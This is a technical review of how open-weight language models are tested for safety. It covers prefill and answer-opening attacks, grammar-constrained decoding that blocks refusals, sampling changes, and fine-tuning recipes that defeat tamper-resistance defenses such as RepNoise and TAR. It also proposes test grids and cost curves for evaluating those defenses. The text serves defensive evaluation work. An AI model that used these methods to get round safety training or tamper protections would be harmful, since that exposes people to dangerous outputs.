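Many newer models reason in a separate stage before they answer, which can help them resist these attacks. When the researchers supplied the start of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, the model mostly recovered and gave harmful answers to only 25% of requests. When they skipped the reasoning and supplied the start of the final answer, it gave harmful answers to at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also lowered its score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 points, from a normal score of 96.2%. But an attacker can avoid most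 of this loss by using an opening tailored to GPT-OSS, which succeeded 92.2% of the time and lowered the score by only 4.8 points.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested the effect of position by putting the same text in two places. The text raised the average attack success rate across 32 open models by at most 5 percentage points when it came at the end of the user's message. The strongest version raised the rate by 35 points when it came after the marker that opens the model's turn and the models reasoned first, and by 41 points when they didn't reason first. The rate for Seed-OSS-36B rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. The researchers suggest that models learn to judge what comes before the marker and to continue what comes after it.

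Li and colleagues rank GPT-OSS as the safest family, which is hard to reconcile with the 99% above. Their worst result for GPT-OSS-120B on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, was 35.2%. The two studies used different requests and judges, but they also differed in the range of attacks. Li and colleagues used one style of opening at two strengths, whereas Struppek and colleagues used 23 strategies and found that generic agreeable openings were among the least effective, averaging 19.6%. Li and colleagues also kept each vendor's default sampling settings throughout. They reported the maximum over the attacks they tried, which is good practice, but a maximum over a narrow set can still be far too low.

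The 35.2% came from GPT-OSS-120B with little reasoning. The same attack scored 0% when the model used its full reasoning mode. *Fool's Gold* (2026) observes that researchers rarely state which reasoning mode they used in tampering tests, even though the attacker can force the model into a particular mode.

Hosted models can have the same weakness if the provider lets users write the start of the model's answer. In tests by Li and colleagues, this prefilling raised the attack success rate on AdvBench from 1.7% to 59.6% for DeepSeek V3.2, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. So a system can resist prefilling, though an outsider can't easily tell whether a hosted model's resistance comes from its weights or from safeguards around them.

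High temperatures have a milder effect. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran four models on 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures from 0 to 1, with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, the verdict varied across the 20 runs for 18% to 28% of prompts. But the share of full answers was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because the text became less coherent. The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted material, where it isn't obvious that the model should refuse.

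Howard and colleagues sampled at temperatures up to 2, using methods that keep the text coherent by dropping unlikely tokens. On average, their seven models kept 91.9% of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts it normally refused got at least one non-refusal in ten samples. Some of those prompts were harmless, so the rate of dangerous answers must be lower.

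### When the output format rules out a refusal

Programmers often use grammar-constrained decoding to make sure that a model's code is valid. At each step, the software sets the probability of any token that would break the grammar to zero and rescales the rest. The grammar of an ordinary programming language allows essentially no refusals in plain English, so the model can't refuse in the only way it was taught.

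In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) applied a standard Python grammar to requests for malicious code. The average attack success rate rose from 54.9% to 81.8% on five models they ran themselves, and from 22.0% to 67.4% on five they reached through commercial interfaces.

The researchers also measured how often the code did what the request asked. That share was lower than the share judged harmful. It rose from 36.6% to 54.6% on the local models and from 11.0% to 36.6% on the others. On one benchmark, Llama 3 8B produced more code that the judge called harmful, but the share that carried out the request fell from 34.0% to 27.0%. A tester who reports only the share judged harmful will overstate the danger.

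Under the grammar, GPT-5 often responded with a Python statement that does nothing, which is roughly equivalent to a refusal. When the researchers removed that statement from the grammar, the attack's success rate on one benchmark rose from 55.5% to 70.3%. The model's safe behavior had depended on wording that the user could remove, as it does in English.

### Filters that come with the weights

A filter is usually a second model that reads the request, the answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Developers can release one with an open-weight model, and it can be very effective. Struppek and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if two such models, GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Qwen3Guard, both judged the answer harmful. A company running either of them on its chatbot's output, with the same instructions, would therefore have caught nearly all of the successful attacks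 in that study.

A person who downloads the weights can run the model without the output filter, which the company's customers can't do. For this reason, Casper and colleagues don't list output filters among the safeguards specific to open-weight models, though they say releasing the filters is valuable.

Even honest deployers have some reason to skip a filter. In the tests by Howard and colleagues, LlamaGuard-4, a filter that screened prompts, added between 4.5% and 18.7% to typical response times and needed a second graphics card. A developer who relies on a filter should therefore make two claims, one for deployers who keep it on and one for people who run the weights alone. Test results that include the filter can support only the first claim.

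### Repairs in the weights and repairs in the software

Qi and colleagues tried to make refusal training deeper. They built 256 examples in which the first k tokens of a harmful answer lead abruptly into a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to raise P(refusal | x, h₁…hₖ), the probability of the refusal given the request x and those k tokens. k was zero half the time, as in ordinary refusal training, and otherwise a random number up to 100. They mixed in harmless requests to keep the model useful.

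| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changed sampling settings, requests from Huang and colleagues | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, requests from Qi and colleagues | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimized text added to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model lost about two points on a test of general helpfulness. The safety improvement is large for so little training, and because the change is in the weights, every downloaded copy has it. However, the supplied openings were only the first tokens of harmful answers and did not include the more elaborate strategies that came later. Attacks using optimized text still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests, and the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

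Other repairs to the weights show how easily training can stop one form of an attack but not similar ones. Lin and colleagues retrained Vicuna on answers that begin with a space, which cut the success of the extra-space attack to 23%, compared with 99% after the same training without the spaces. Attacks that used punctuation marks instead still worked. *INSEP* (2026), which mainly defends against edits that remove a model's refusals, checks for this problem more carefully by training refusals against 86 answer openings in a range of styles and testing them against different ones.

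To defend against attacks that use a grammar to restrict a model's output to code, Zhang and colleagues trained models to produce varied, harmless, unrelated code when they can't refuse in English. The variety makes it hard for an attacker to ban the safe output without also banning structures that malicious programs need. On the three models they retrained, attacks using the standard grammar were less successful after retraining than plain requests had been before it.

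Repairs to the decoding software are a different matter. The method that Howard and colleagues propose, refusal-gated decoding, works as follows:

1. The software starts an answer greedily, whatever temperature the user chose.
2. After each token, it checks whether the text could still be the start of a known refusal.
3. If the greedy answer turns out to be a refusal, the software returns it.
4. If not, the software throws those tokens away and samples a fresh answer at the chosen temperature.

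At temperature 2, this preserved 98.3% of refusals instead of 91.9%, and it added only 2% to 4% to the typical response time for prompts the model doesn't refuse. The method takes advantage of shallow alignment, since a few stock words are enough to identify a refusal. It's a good choice for a company that wants varied text from its writing assistant without losing refusals. It does nothing against a user who runs ordinary sampling code, and Howard and colleagues present it only as a way to stop the temperature from overriding the developer's refusal policy.

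SafeDecoding, an earlier method that shifts the first few tokens toward the predictions of a safety-tuned model, has the same limit, and so does an optimized system prompt. The prompt in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* lowered the rate of harmful answers from 9.8% to 1.6% on average, but it has no effect if the person running the model leaves it out.

Some safeguards depend on the training software. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning objective that keeps the first five tokens of each answer close to the original model's predictions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with this objective and 88.9% with the standard one. A hosted fine-tuning service could impose the objective on its customers, but someone training downloaded weights would use the standard one.

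### A grid of settings to test

A reasonable grid for an open-weight chat model might look like this, with filters off in every cell.

| Setting | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Chat template | Recommended; none; recommended with a small formatting error |
| System prompt | Recommended; empty; an ordinary one from another product |
| Reasoning stage | On; skipped |
| Temperature | 0; the vendor's default; 2, with unlikely tokens dropped |
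| Start of the answer | Model's own; generic; specific to the request; tailored to the model |
| Output format | Free text; a standard code grammar |

There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 432 cells. Testing 179 requests with one sample each would produce about 77,000 answers, slightly more than the 70,080 that Larsen collected across four models. Some cells don't apply to some models, and the grammar cells need requests for code. A tester with less money should start with the answer openings, which had the largest effects on newer models, and then vary the other settings around the worst cells.

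One sample per cell is enough to find the bad regions but not to measure them. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Those numbers are for finding a model's usual response, but an attacker who needs only one success will try more times.

There are two sensible ways to summarize the grid. Let N be the number of requests, and let s(r, c) be 1 if the model gives a harmful answer to request r in cell c and 0 otherwise.

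Worst cell = max over c of (1/N) Σᵣ s(r, c)

Any cell = (1/N) Σᵣ max over c of s(r, c)

The worst-cell rate applies to an attacker who uses one configuration for every request. The any-cell rate applies to an attacker who switches configurations for each request, and it can be much higher. In tests by Struppek and colleagues on the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, the best general strategy succeeded on about 32% of requests, but for 75% of requests at least one of the 23 strategies succeeded. A report should give both rates and the rate under the recommended settings, and should name the worst configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

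Averages over cells should not replace these figures. *INSEP* reports mean harm over two forms of prefilling and all attack seeds. That average is useful for comparing defenses, but it may hide a form of attack that works well.

The worst result among 432 cells will be partly due to luck. If the true rate were 5% everywhere and the cells were independent, the highest measured rate would still be around 10% with 179 requests per cell. The tester should rerun the worst few cells on new requests and report the second result. The any-cell rate needs a control with the same total number of tries under the recommended settings, like the one that exposed DeepSeek-R1.

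It also helps to check with an ordinary benchmark that the model still works in the worst cell, and to compare it with a copy edited to remove its refusals. Struppek and colleagues got harmful answers to 98.3% of requests from such a copy of GPT-OSS-120B. The rate was about the same for the original model when they supplied the start of its final answer, so refusal training was providing almost no protection in that configuration.

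For a hosted model, the tester can drop the cells that users can't reach, as long as the provider's servers enforce the limit. If the provider later decides to let customers supply answer openings or grammars, the tester adds the corresponding cells back before the feature launches.

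## Testing tamper resistance under other training recipes

Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it for harmful uses, and RepNoise and TAR are meant to make that fine-tuning fail. The two research groups published their code and the protected models, so Qi and colleagues could repeat the original attacks and change one part of the training recipe at a time.

### How RepNoise works

As a language model processes text, each layer turns it into a set of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. Refusal training mostly leaves the representations of harmful text intact, so an attacker only has to teach the model to use them again. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to destroy them instead. Their method trains the model to minimize

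L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

L_harmless is the model's error when it predicts harmless text, so keeping it low keeps the model useful. L_noise measures how far the representations of harmful answers are from random noise. L_harmful is the error on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training increases it. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

A training step goes like this:

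1. The software draws some harmless text and some harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal.
2. It ignores the words that the two versions share, so that training doesn't scramble the question itself.
3. At every layer, it compares the representation of the harmful answer with random noise and checks how well that layer already predicts the answer.
4. It changes the weights to reduce L.

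Most of the defense's protection comes from the noise term. Rosati and colleagues scored answers with a classifier that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. Without the noise term, all but the weakest of their six main attacks brought the score to at least 0.64. The defense gave no protection when the researchers left the first ten layers unchanged during defensive training.

Rosati and colleagues claimed that RepNoise was the first defense against "in-distribution" harmful fine-tuning that works when the defender has no control after release. In-distribution means that the attacker's examples come from the same source as the defender's. In the main tests they were the same examples, which the paper calls the best case for the defender. The attacks trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, at three learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵. The undefended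 model's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise it stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise worked about as well when the attack used categories of harm left out of the defensive training.

### How TAR works

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model against simulated attacks, mainly to keep it from answering questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

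TAR starts with a step similar to RepNoise. It gives every token a fixed random set of numbers and trains the model's representations of dangerous text to line up with them. This alone brings accuracy on biology questions down to 27.3%, close to the 25% that guessing would give, but fine-tuning attacks raise it again to an average of 61.6%. The second stage is supposed to prevent that recovery. It looks for weights θ that minimize

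λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated fine-tuning attack, E is the average over several such attacks, and L_TR is low when the attacked model is still bad at dangerous text. L_retain is low when the model still handles ordinary text well, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The procedure is:

1. Fine-tune the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
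2. At points along the way, test the attacked model on dangerous text that the simulated attacker didn't train on.
3. Calculate which change to the attacked model's weights would reduce L_TR, and apply that change to the weights from before the attack. (Tracing the effect exactly through 64 steps would cost too much.)
4. Adjust for ordinary text as well, then repeat, 750 times in all.

The researchers first defined L_TR to maximize the attacker's prediction error. The model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few simulated steps, but it then fell again. They next rewarded the model for spreading its predictions evenly over the vocabulary, and the predictions stayed evenly spread for all 64 steps.

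The simulated attackers were very similar. The six for biology differed only in their data and their learning rate, which was one of two values. All six used the same optimizer, updated every weight, and started at the full learning rate.

The first version of the paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on 28 test attacks. The current version claims hundreds of steps and uses 26 attacks on the biology model, with various optimizers, learning rates, schedules, batch sizes and datasets. After these attacks, biology accuracy averages 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 61.3% for the best earlier defense. A version of TAR for refusals was much less effective, with harmful requests succeeding 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary refusal-trained model.

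### One change at a time

Qi and colleagues report many of their results only as graphs, so some entries lack exact figures. The TAR column gives accuracy on biology questions, on which the undefended model scores about 71%.

| Change to the recipe | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| None, as published | Harmfulness of 0.08 to 0.13 | No recovery in two of three attacks, about 45% in the third |
| Five runs with shuffled data | Worst run close to the undefended model at two of three learning rates | Worst run above 60% in all three attacks |
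| Standard trainer | About as harmful as the undefended model | More consistent recovery |
| Longer warm-up, then decay | Not tested as a separate change | Most of the accuracy back every time |
| LoRA | Not tested | Most of the accuracy back |
| Harmless or unrelated data | Most of the harmful behavior back | Most of the accuracy back |

Training software normally shuffles the examples, so their order differs between runs. The RepNoise attack script had shuffling switched off. TAR's script appeared to shuffle, but Tamirisa and colleagues later found that a Hugging Face component had been replacing their random seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks used only data orders that had already appeared in the simulated attacks used to train the defense. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data properly and left the attacks otherwise unchanged, at least one of five runs raised TAR's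 biology score from about 25% to over 60%. The published scores did fall within the range of the five runs.

The standard Hugging Face trainer made the attacks on TAR more reliable, as it had with RepNoise. But using it doesn't always break a defense. Rosati and colleagues had themselves attacked RepNoise with it in an appendix, using 100 examples from the defender's source, and harmfulness reached only 0.06. Qi and colleagues used at least ten times as many examples and higher learning rates. Someone who ran only the smaller test would have wrongly concluded that the trainer made no difference.

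Qi and colleagues also checked whether overlapping data explained the RepNoise result, since 75.3% of the original test questions appeared in the training and attack sets. They built new attack and test sets with no overlap, and the protected model was still about as harmful after the attack as the unprotected one.

The next change is to the learning-rate schedule. A warm-up starts training with very small steps and builds up to the full learning rate. One of TAR's published attacks used a 30-step warm-up and then a constant rate. With shuffled data, it worked only some of the time. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and then lowered the rate gradually, and the attack worked consistently. They estimated that the two attacks needed the same amount of computing.

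The learning rate schedule that beat TAR was already the default in Rosati and colleagues' attacks on RepNoise. They used a warm-up lasting 10% of the run, which is 100 steps in a 1,000-step run, followed by a gradual decline.

LoRA, one of the most common ways to fine-tune a model, had broken TAR in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests. Qi and colleagues confirmed this by comparing two attacks with the same settings, except that one changed every weight and the other used LoRA. The failure was easy to overlook because only two of the original 28 attacks used LoRA, too few to change the average much.

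### Why the schedule matters to TAR

At each step t, fine-tuning changes the weights by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · uₜ

where uₜ is the direction the optimizer calculates from the error and ηₜ is the learning rate at that step. If η is the full rate, the first ten learning rates add up to 10η with no warm-up, about 1.8η with a 30-step warm-up and 0.55η with a 100-step warm-up.

Qi and colleagues plotted the attacks on TAR and saw the model's error rise sharply in the first few steps of the two published recipes, along with extremely large gradients (the slopes that set the direction of each update). They suspect that these early updates damage the model so badly that the rest of the training can't repair it. With the longer warm-up, the spike mostly disappeared and the error fell smoothly toward zero.

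A result from Tamirisa and colleagues fits this suspicion well. In the cases where TAR keeps dangerous knowledge from coming back, the attacked model also does badly on general knowledge. In preliminary tests, models with many of the other defenses kept their general knowledge after an attack. The attacker seems to have wrecked the TAR model rather than ended up with a good model that lacks one subject. Tamirisa and colleagues find this acceptable, because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. That's reasonable, since a model that stopped working whenever anyone tried to misuse it would be a very good safeguard.

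The attack fails only if the attacker starts with large steps. Every simulated attacker started this way, so the training rewarded any starting point from which large steps fail, without requiring small steps to fail too. The switch to evenly spread predictions was meant to prevent a defense that works only at the beginning, and in one of Tamirisa and colleagues' tests the attacker's error stayed high for 1,000 steps. But early damage that later steps never repaired would also keep the error high.

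If Qi and colleagues are right, TAR's durability depends on the attacker using the learning-rate schedule the defender assumed, and an attacker can change that schedule by editing a line or two of code. Warm-up is a common fix for unstable training, so an attacker may add it without knowing that TAR exists.

TAR's designers could add gentler attackers to the simulation. They had already added an attack that trains on harmless text before dangerous text, which lowered biology accuracy after that attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. They expect that future work could fix the remaining weaknesses in the same way. However, adding gentler attackers would help only future releases, and a 100-step warm-up doesn't fit into a 64-step simulation. The fix would need either longer simulated attacks, which take more compute, or a compressed warm-up, which might not carry over to the full one.

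### Recovery from harmless data

Both groups described their methods as taking something out of the model. Rosati and colleagues wrote of "removing information about harmful representations", and TAR's first stage is a form of unlearning, which means training a model to lose specific knowledge. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still places RepNoise among the defenses that work by eliminating harmful representations.

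A simple way to test the claim that a model's weights hold no information about a subject is to train the model on data that also contain none. If the ability comes back, the model must have kept it in some form, because the new data couldn't have supplied it.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples and recovered most of the harmful behavior. They did this with two datasets, one that taught the model to play an obedient assistant and one made up of ordinary instructions chosen by how the model represents them internally. The second is the cleaner test because, with the first, they also asked the harmful questions under the obedient persona.

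For TAR, training on only the "retain" text, which the defense is supposed to leave alone, recovered most of the biology score with the longer warm-up, regardless of the trainer.

The retain text may not have been entirely unrelated, because it came from a biology-related collection that another language model had sorted into 7,558 passages to forget and 42,426 to keep, and that model may have misfiled some. But a few misfiled biology passages can't easily explain why fine-tuning on biology text could also restore the TAR model's scores on chemical weapons and cybersecurity, which had fallen as a side effect of the biology defense.

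So the tests show at most that the defenses made the information harder to reach under certain recipes, not that either defense removed it. Rosati and colleagues did have some direct evidence of removal. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless inputs using the model's internal activity, and these did worse on the RepNoise model than on the original. But this shows only that the information was less visible to one kind of classifier, and fine-tuning can use information that a simple classifier misses.

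Harmless data don't always undo the defense. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biology model on economics text, its economics score rose by 5 points, but its score on the dangerous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This result and Qi and colleagues' can both be right, because Tamirisa and colleagues used a tenth of the learning rate and text further from biology. Claims that a defense survives harmless fine-tuning therefore need to specify the training recipe, just as claims about harmful fine-tuning do.

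### What the original papers had disclosed

Rosati and colleagues had already acknowledged some of the weaknesses that Qi and colleagues exposed. They reported that a higher learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, with 10,000 examples, raised harmfulness to 0.74, and that 100 harmful examples from a different source did the same. They also reported that results depended heavily on the random seed. With one seed the defense survived three passes through the data at the highest of the three main learning rates, and with another it failed after a single pass. They gave this sensitivity as their reason for not averaging over seeds in the main results.

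The appendix shows that an attack within the range of the main results succeeded, but this isn't reflected in the six low scores in the main table. A footnote says RepNoise is not yet "a comprehensive defence", but it mentions only stronger attacks with a thorough search for good settings, and changing a seed requires neither a stronger attack nor a thorough search.

Tamirisa and colleagues also reported the defense's weakness to LoRA and to some unfamiliar learning rates, and they say that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance. After the retest, they explained the shuffling fault, corrected it and cut their claim to hundreds of steps. They now find that the defense holds consistently for 500 steps under different data orders, after which results start to vary. This is compatible with the retest, which ran for 1,000 steps. It also means that an attacker may be able to break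 the defense by training for another 500 steps.

The "retain" data for the first version accidentally included a lot of the biology that the model was supposed to forget. The model's developers cleaned the data and retrained, and the second version no longer reveals its knowledge when the tester changes the prompt format. But Qi and colleagues ran their recipe tests on this second version, and fine-tuning still recovered the knowledge.

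The second version also performs poorly even before anyone attacks it. It often answers harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, with gibberish. Its accuracy falls from 74.4% to 4.8% on grade-school mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming problems. It also answers more harmful requests of other kinds, with the rate on one benchmark rising from 22.2% to 32.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported a loss of about 10 points on a general knowledge test, which suggests much less damage.

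Either defense might still keep honest customers from removing a safeguard by accident. The evidence for this is better for TAR, because of the economics test, though that test covered one subject at a low learning rate. The evidence for RepNoise is mixed. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned an undefended model and a RepNoise model on 52,002 ordinary instructions, then rated their answers to harmful questions from 1 (harmless) to 5. The undefended model went from 1.02 to 1.68, and the RepNoise model went from 1.16 to 2.13. In another test, with ten examples that teach absolute obedience, the undefended model reached 4.2 and the RepNoise model 3.4. Rosati and colleagues count both results as successful defenses, but RepNoise did slightly worse than no defense in the first test, which is closer to an honest customer's situation.

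### A minimum test list

The settings that mattered in these two cases make a short list, which a developer can use before claiming that a safeguard survives fine-tuning.

| Part of the recipe | Values to test | What happened when testers left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | At least five, each with its own data order | Both defenses looked reliable after lucky runs |
| Trainer | The developer's own; a popular library | RepNoise lost its apparent advantage |
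| Schedule | Full rate from the start; short warm-up; long warm-up with decay | TAR failed under an ordinary schedule |
| Learning rate | Low; middle; just below the rate that ruins the model | RepNoise failed at nearly four times the highest rate in its main tests |
| Tuning method | All weights; LoRA | TAR's simulation had no LoRA, and LoRA broke the defense |
| Data | Harmful, from the developer's source; harmful, from another source; harmless | Both defenses failed on data they hadn't prepared for |

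Testing every combination would take 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 540 runs. A smaller plan is to start with one ordinary recipe and change one part at a time, which gives nine recipes, and then add a tenth that combines the most damaging values. With five seeds each, that makes 50 runs. TAR's defensive training involves 750 simulated attacks of 64 steps each, or 48,000 steps of fine-tuning, which is about as much as 48 attacks of 1,000 steps, so a group with enough compute to build such a defense probably has enough to test it.

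Evaluators should also run the same ten recipes on the undefended reference model. If an attack fails on that model too, the recipe itself is bad, and its failure is not evidence about the defense.

Five seeds will catch an attack that usually works, but they can miss one that works occasionally. If an attack succeeds in a share p of runs, the chance that it fails in all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2, that chance is about 33% for five runs, and it takes 14 runs to bring it below 5%. So when the five results for a recipe are far apart, or one is much worse than the rest, the tester should run more seeds before calling the defense safe.

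The report should give the worst run for each recipe, from the defender's point of view. Tamirisa and colleagues now use three seeds for each attack but report the average, whereas an attacker can keep the best of the three models. Testers should also check that changing the seed changes the run. If two runs with different seeds produce practically identical error curves, the software is probably ignoring the seeds, as it did with TAR.

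After each attack, the tester should give the model an ordinary benchmark as well as the dangerous questions. If the model fails both, the attack has broken it, and a gentler recipe may work. A spike in the error curve during the first few steps is a reason to try a longer warm-up. Adjusting the recipe this way makes the test partly adaptive, because the tester is responding to how the particular defense behaves, but anyone who fine-tunes models for a living would know to do it.

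The harmless-data runs show whether honest customers will damage the safeguard by accident, and they test any claim that the model has lost the information. A developer who claims only that customers won't cause this accidental damage can test only the recipes that customers use. A claim about attackers requires testing all six rows, which still cover only attacks that train the model. The training-free attacks that Kuo and colleagues used against later defenses need separate tests.

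## Testing tamper resistance under longer, tuned and training-free attacks

The attacker also chooses how long to train, how thoroughly to search for good settings, and whether to train at all, and the tests listed above don't cover these choices. In 2026 researchers varied all three, mostly against defenses newer than TAR. Training length is the easiest to change, since the attacker only has to leave the program running.

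### Four pictures of the attacker

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defenses against harmful fine-tuning and sorted their training objectives into four templates. All four start from an ordinary alignment loss,

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

L_s is low when a model with weights θ refuses harmful requests, and L_c is low when it handles harmless ones well. Each template then adds, in effect, a guess about what the attacker will do.

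The robust-basin template looks for weights that still refuse after a small disturbance. The defender minimizes

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ · L_c(θ)

where δ is a change to the weights or to the model's internal activity, and Δ is the set of changes the defender prepares for. Vaccine disturbs the activity. VAA disturbs the weights and gives extra attention to whichever group of training examples the model currently handles worse. Both assume an attacker who stays near the released weights. But T steps of fine-tuning can move the weights by as much as η₁‖u₁‖ + … + η_T‖u_T‖, in the notation used for TAR's learning-rate schedule. That sum grows with every step, and Δ stays the size the defender chose.

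The information-removal template, which includes RepNoise, minimizes

L_align(θ) − β · L_h(θ) + α · R_purge(θ; D_h)

L_h is the model's error on a set D_h of harmful answers, and R_purge is a general version of RepNoise's noise term. The assumed attacker needs the representations that existed at the time of the purge, but an attacker who trains for long enough may be able to build new ones.

In the look-ahead template, the defender simulates an attack and penalizes the result:

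L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

TAR simulates 64 steps of an attack. Booster simulates one step and penalizes the resulting drop in error on harmful data. CTRAP also simulates one step, but it trains the attacked model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation, leaving the attacker with a broken model. These defenses assume that the real attack will resemble the simulated one, including in length.

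The coupling template has no simulated attack. It minimizes

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

where D_c is a set of harmless examples and L_couple ties progress on harmful text to damage elsewhere. SDD does this through its data, by training the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text. SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), works on the gradients. If g_h and g_c are the gradients of the harmful and harmless errors, SEAM lowers the cosine of the angle between them. When the attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the harmful error, the harmless error changes by roughly

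−η · ‖g_h‖ · ‖g_c‖ · cos(g_h, g_c)

If the cosine is negative, the error on harmless examples goes up. This is only a first-order estimate at the released weights, and nothing keeps the cosine negative after a few hundred steps. An attacker might also train on harmless examples to repair the damage. The SEAM paper tests several adaptive attacks but leaves to future work those that try to preserve the model's capabilities.

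### Training for longer

To test the effect of attack length, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the fifteen defenses (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method) to four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. They left out SEAM and the information-removal template. They used LoRA to fine-tune each defended model and its undefended reference on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three passes through the data (3,375 steps). They did this at three learning rates, which makes 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 runs on defended models.

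Harmfulness here is the average StrongREJECT score over 1,000 new requests. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request. Capability is average accuracy on 600 questions from four ordinary benchmarks.

All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release, with a mean rise of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520. A rise doesn't prove that a defense was useless, because the undefended model also gets worse, possibly by much more. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, though, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended model's 0.528.

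Other combinations turned out differently at the same learning rate:

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

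The attack on Vaccine produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one the attacker downloaded. VAA was designed to preserve refusals, but on Qwen3 it worked more like a self-destruct mechanism. The model's final capability of 0.255 is roughly the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

VAA on Zephyr is the exception, since it kept harmfulness low at all three learning rates. But the undefended Zephyr scored 0.664 on capability before any attack, and the defended one scored 0.425. If guessing scores about 0.25, the defense removed more than half of the model's margin over guessing. Zloczower and colleagues also say they can't tell whether VAA would still have worked after four or ten epochs.

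Each combination used a single random seed and one dataset, so the individual figures could shift in a repeat. But an unlucky choice of seeds can't plausibly explain a rise in all 72 cases.

A defender could respond by simulating longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, which does this cheaply. It simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning, records how far the weights moved, and reuses that displacement for 1,000 steps of defensive training. The paper also gives an upper bound on the relative error σ in the direction the defender trains in, compared with the ideal direction for a given real attack:

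σ ≤ η · ( M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train) ) + O(η²)

T_train and T_test are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, and the other constants describe how quickly the gradients change. A longer simulation shrinks the second term, but the first grows with T_test whatever the defender does, and the attacker chooses T_test after release. The bound also assumes that the attacker uses the defender's data and learning rate.

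In tests on a small Qwen model, PATCHER did better than the templates would suggest. After a 2,000-step attack with data from the same collection as the defender's, 18.2% of harmful requests in AdvBench succeeded, compared with 56.0% for ordinary refusal training. The protection lasted almost seven times the length of the simulation, which solved much of the problem of longer attacks. But PATCHER's best results still depended on the attacker's choice of data. When the data came from a different collection, Toxic-DPO, 71.4% of requests succeeded against PATCHER and 76.1% against refusal training.

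### Drawing and reading a cost curve

A single result after 1,000 steps can't show whether a defense will hold or is about to fail. Zloczower and colleagues therefore recommend doubling the attacker's effort to see whether the attack becomes more successful, a check taken from older work on adversarial attacks. According to that work, few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

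A *cost curve* extends this check to a whole range of budgets. To draw one:

1. Put the attack budget on the horizontal axis, in steps, training tokens or dollars.
2. Attack the defended model and the undefended reference with the same recipe.
3. Save copies of both along the way, closely spaced at first and further apart later. Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 per run.
4. Measure harmfulness and capability for every copy, and plot them in separate panels with both models in each.

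Tests should include attack budgets well beyond what the developer expects an attacker to have. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares this sort of test to structural engineering, where buildings must be able to carry several times their intended load.

| What the curves look like | How to read them |
|---|---|
| Both models become harmful at the same budget | The defense did nothing against this attack |
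| The defended model becomes harmful later | The defense delayed the attack by the horizontal gap |
| Harmfulness rises and capability falls | The attacker got a damaged model, which may or may not be useful |
| Harmfulness stays low and capability stays normal | The defense held up to the end of the axis |
| Harmfulness stays low, but capability was low at release | The developer paid for safety with the model's usefulness |

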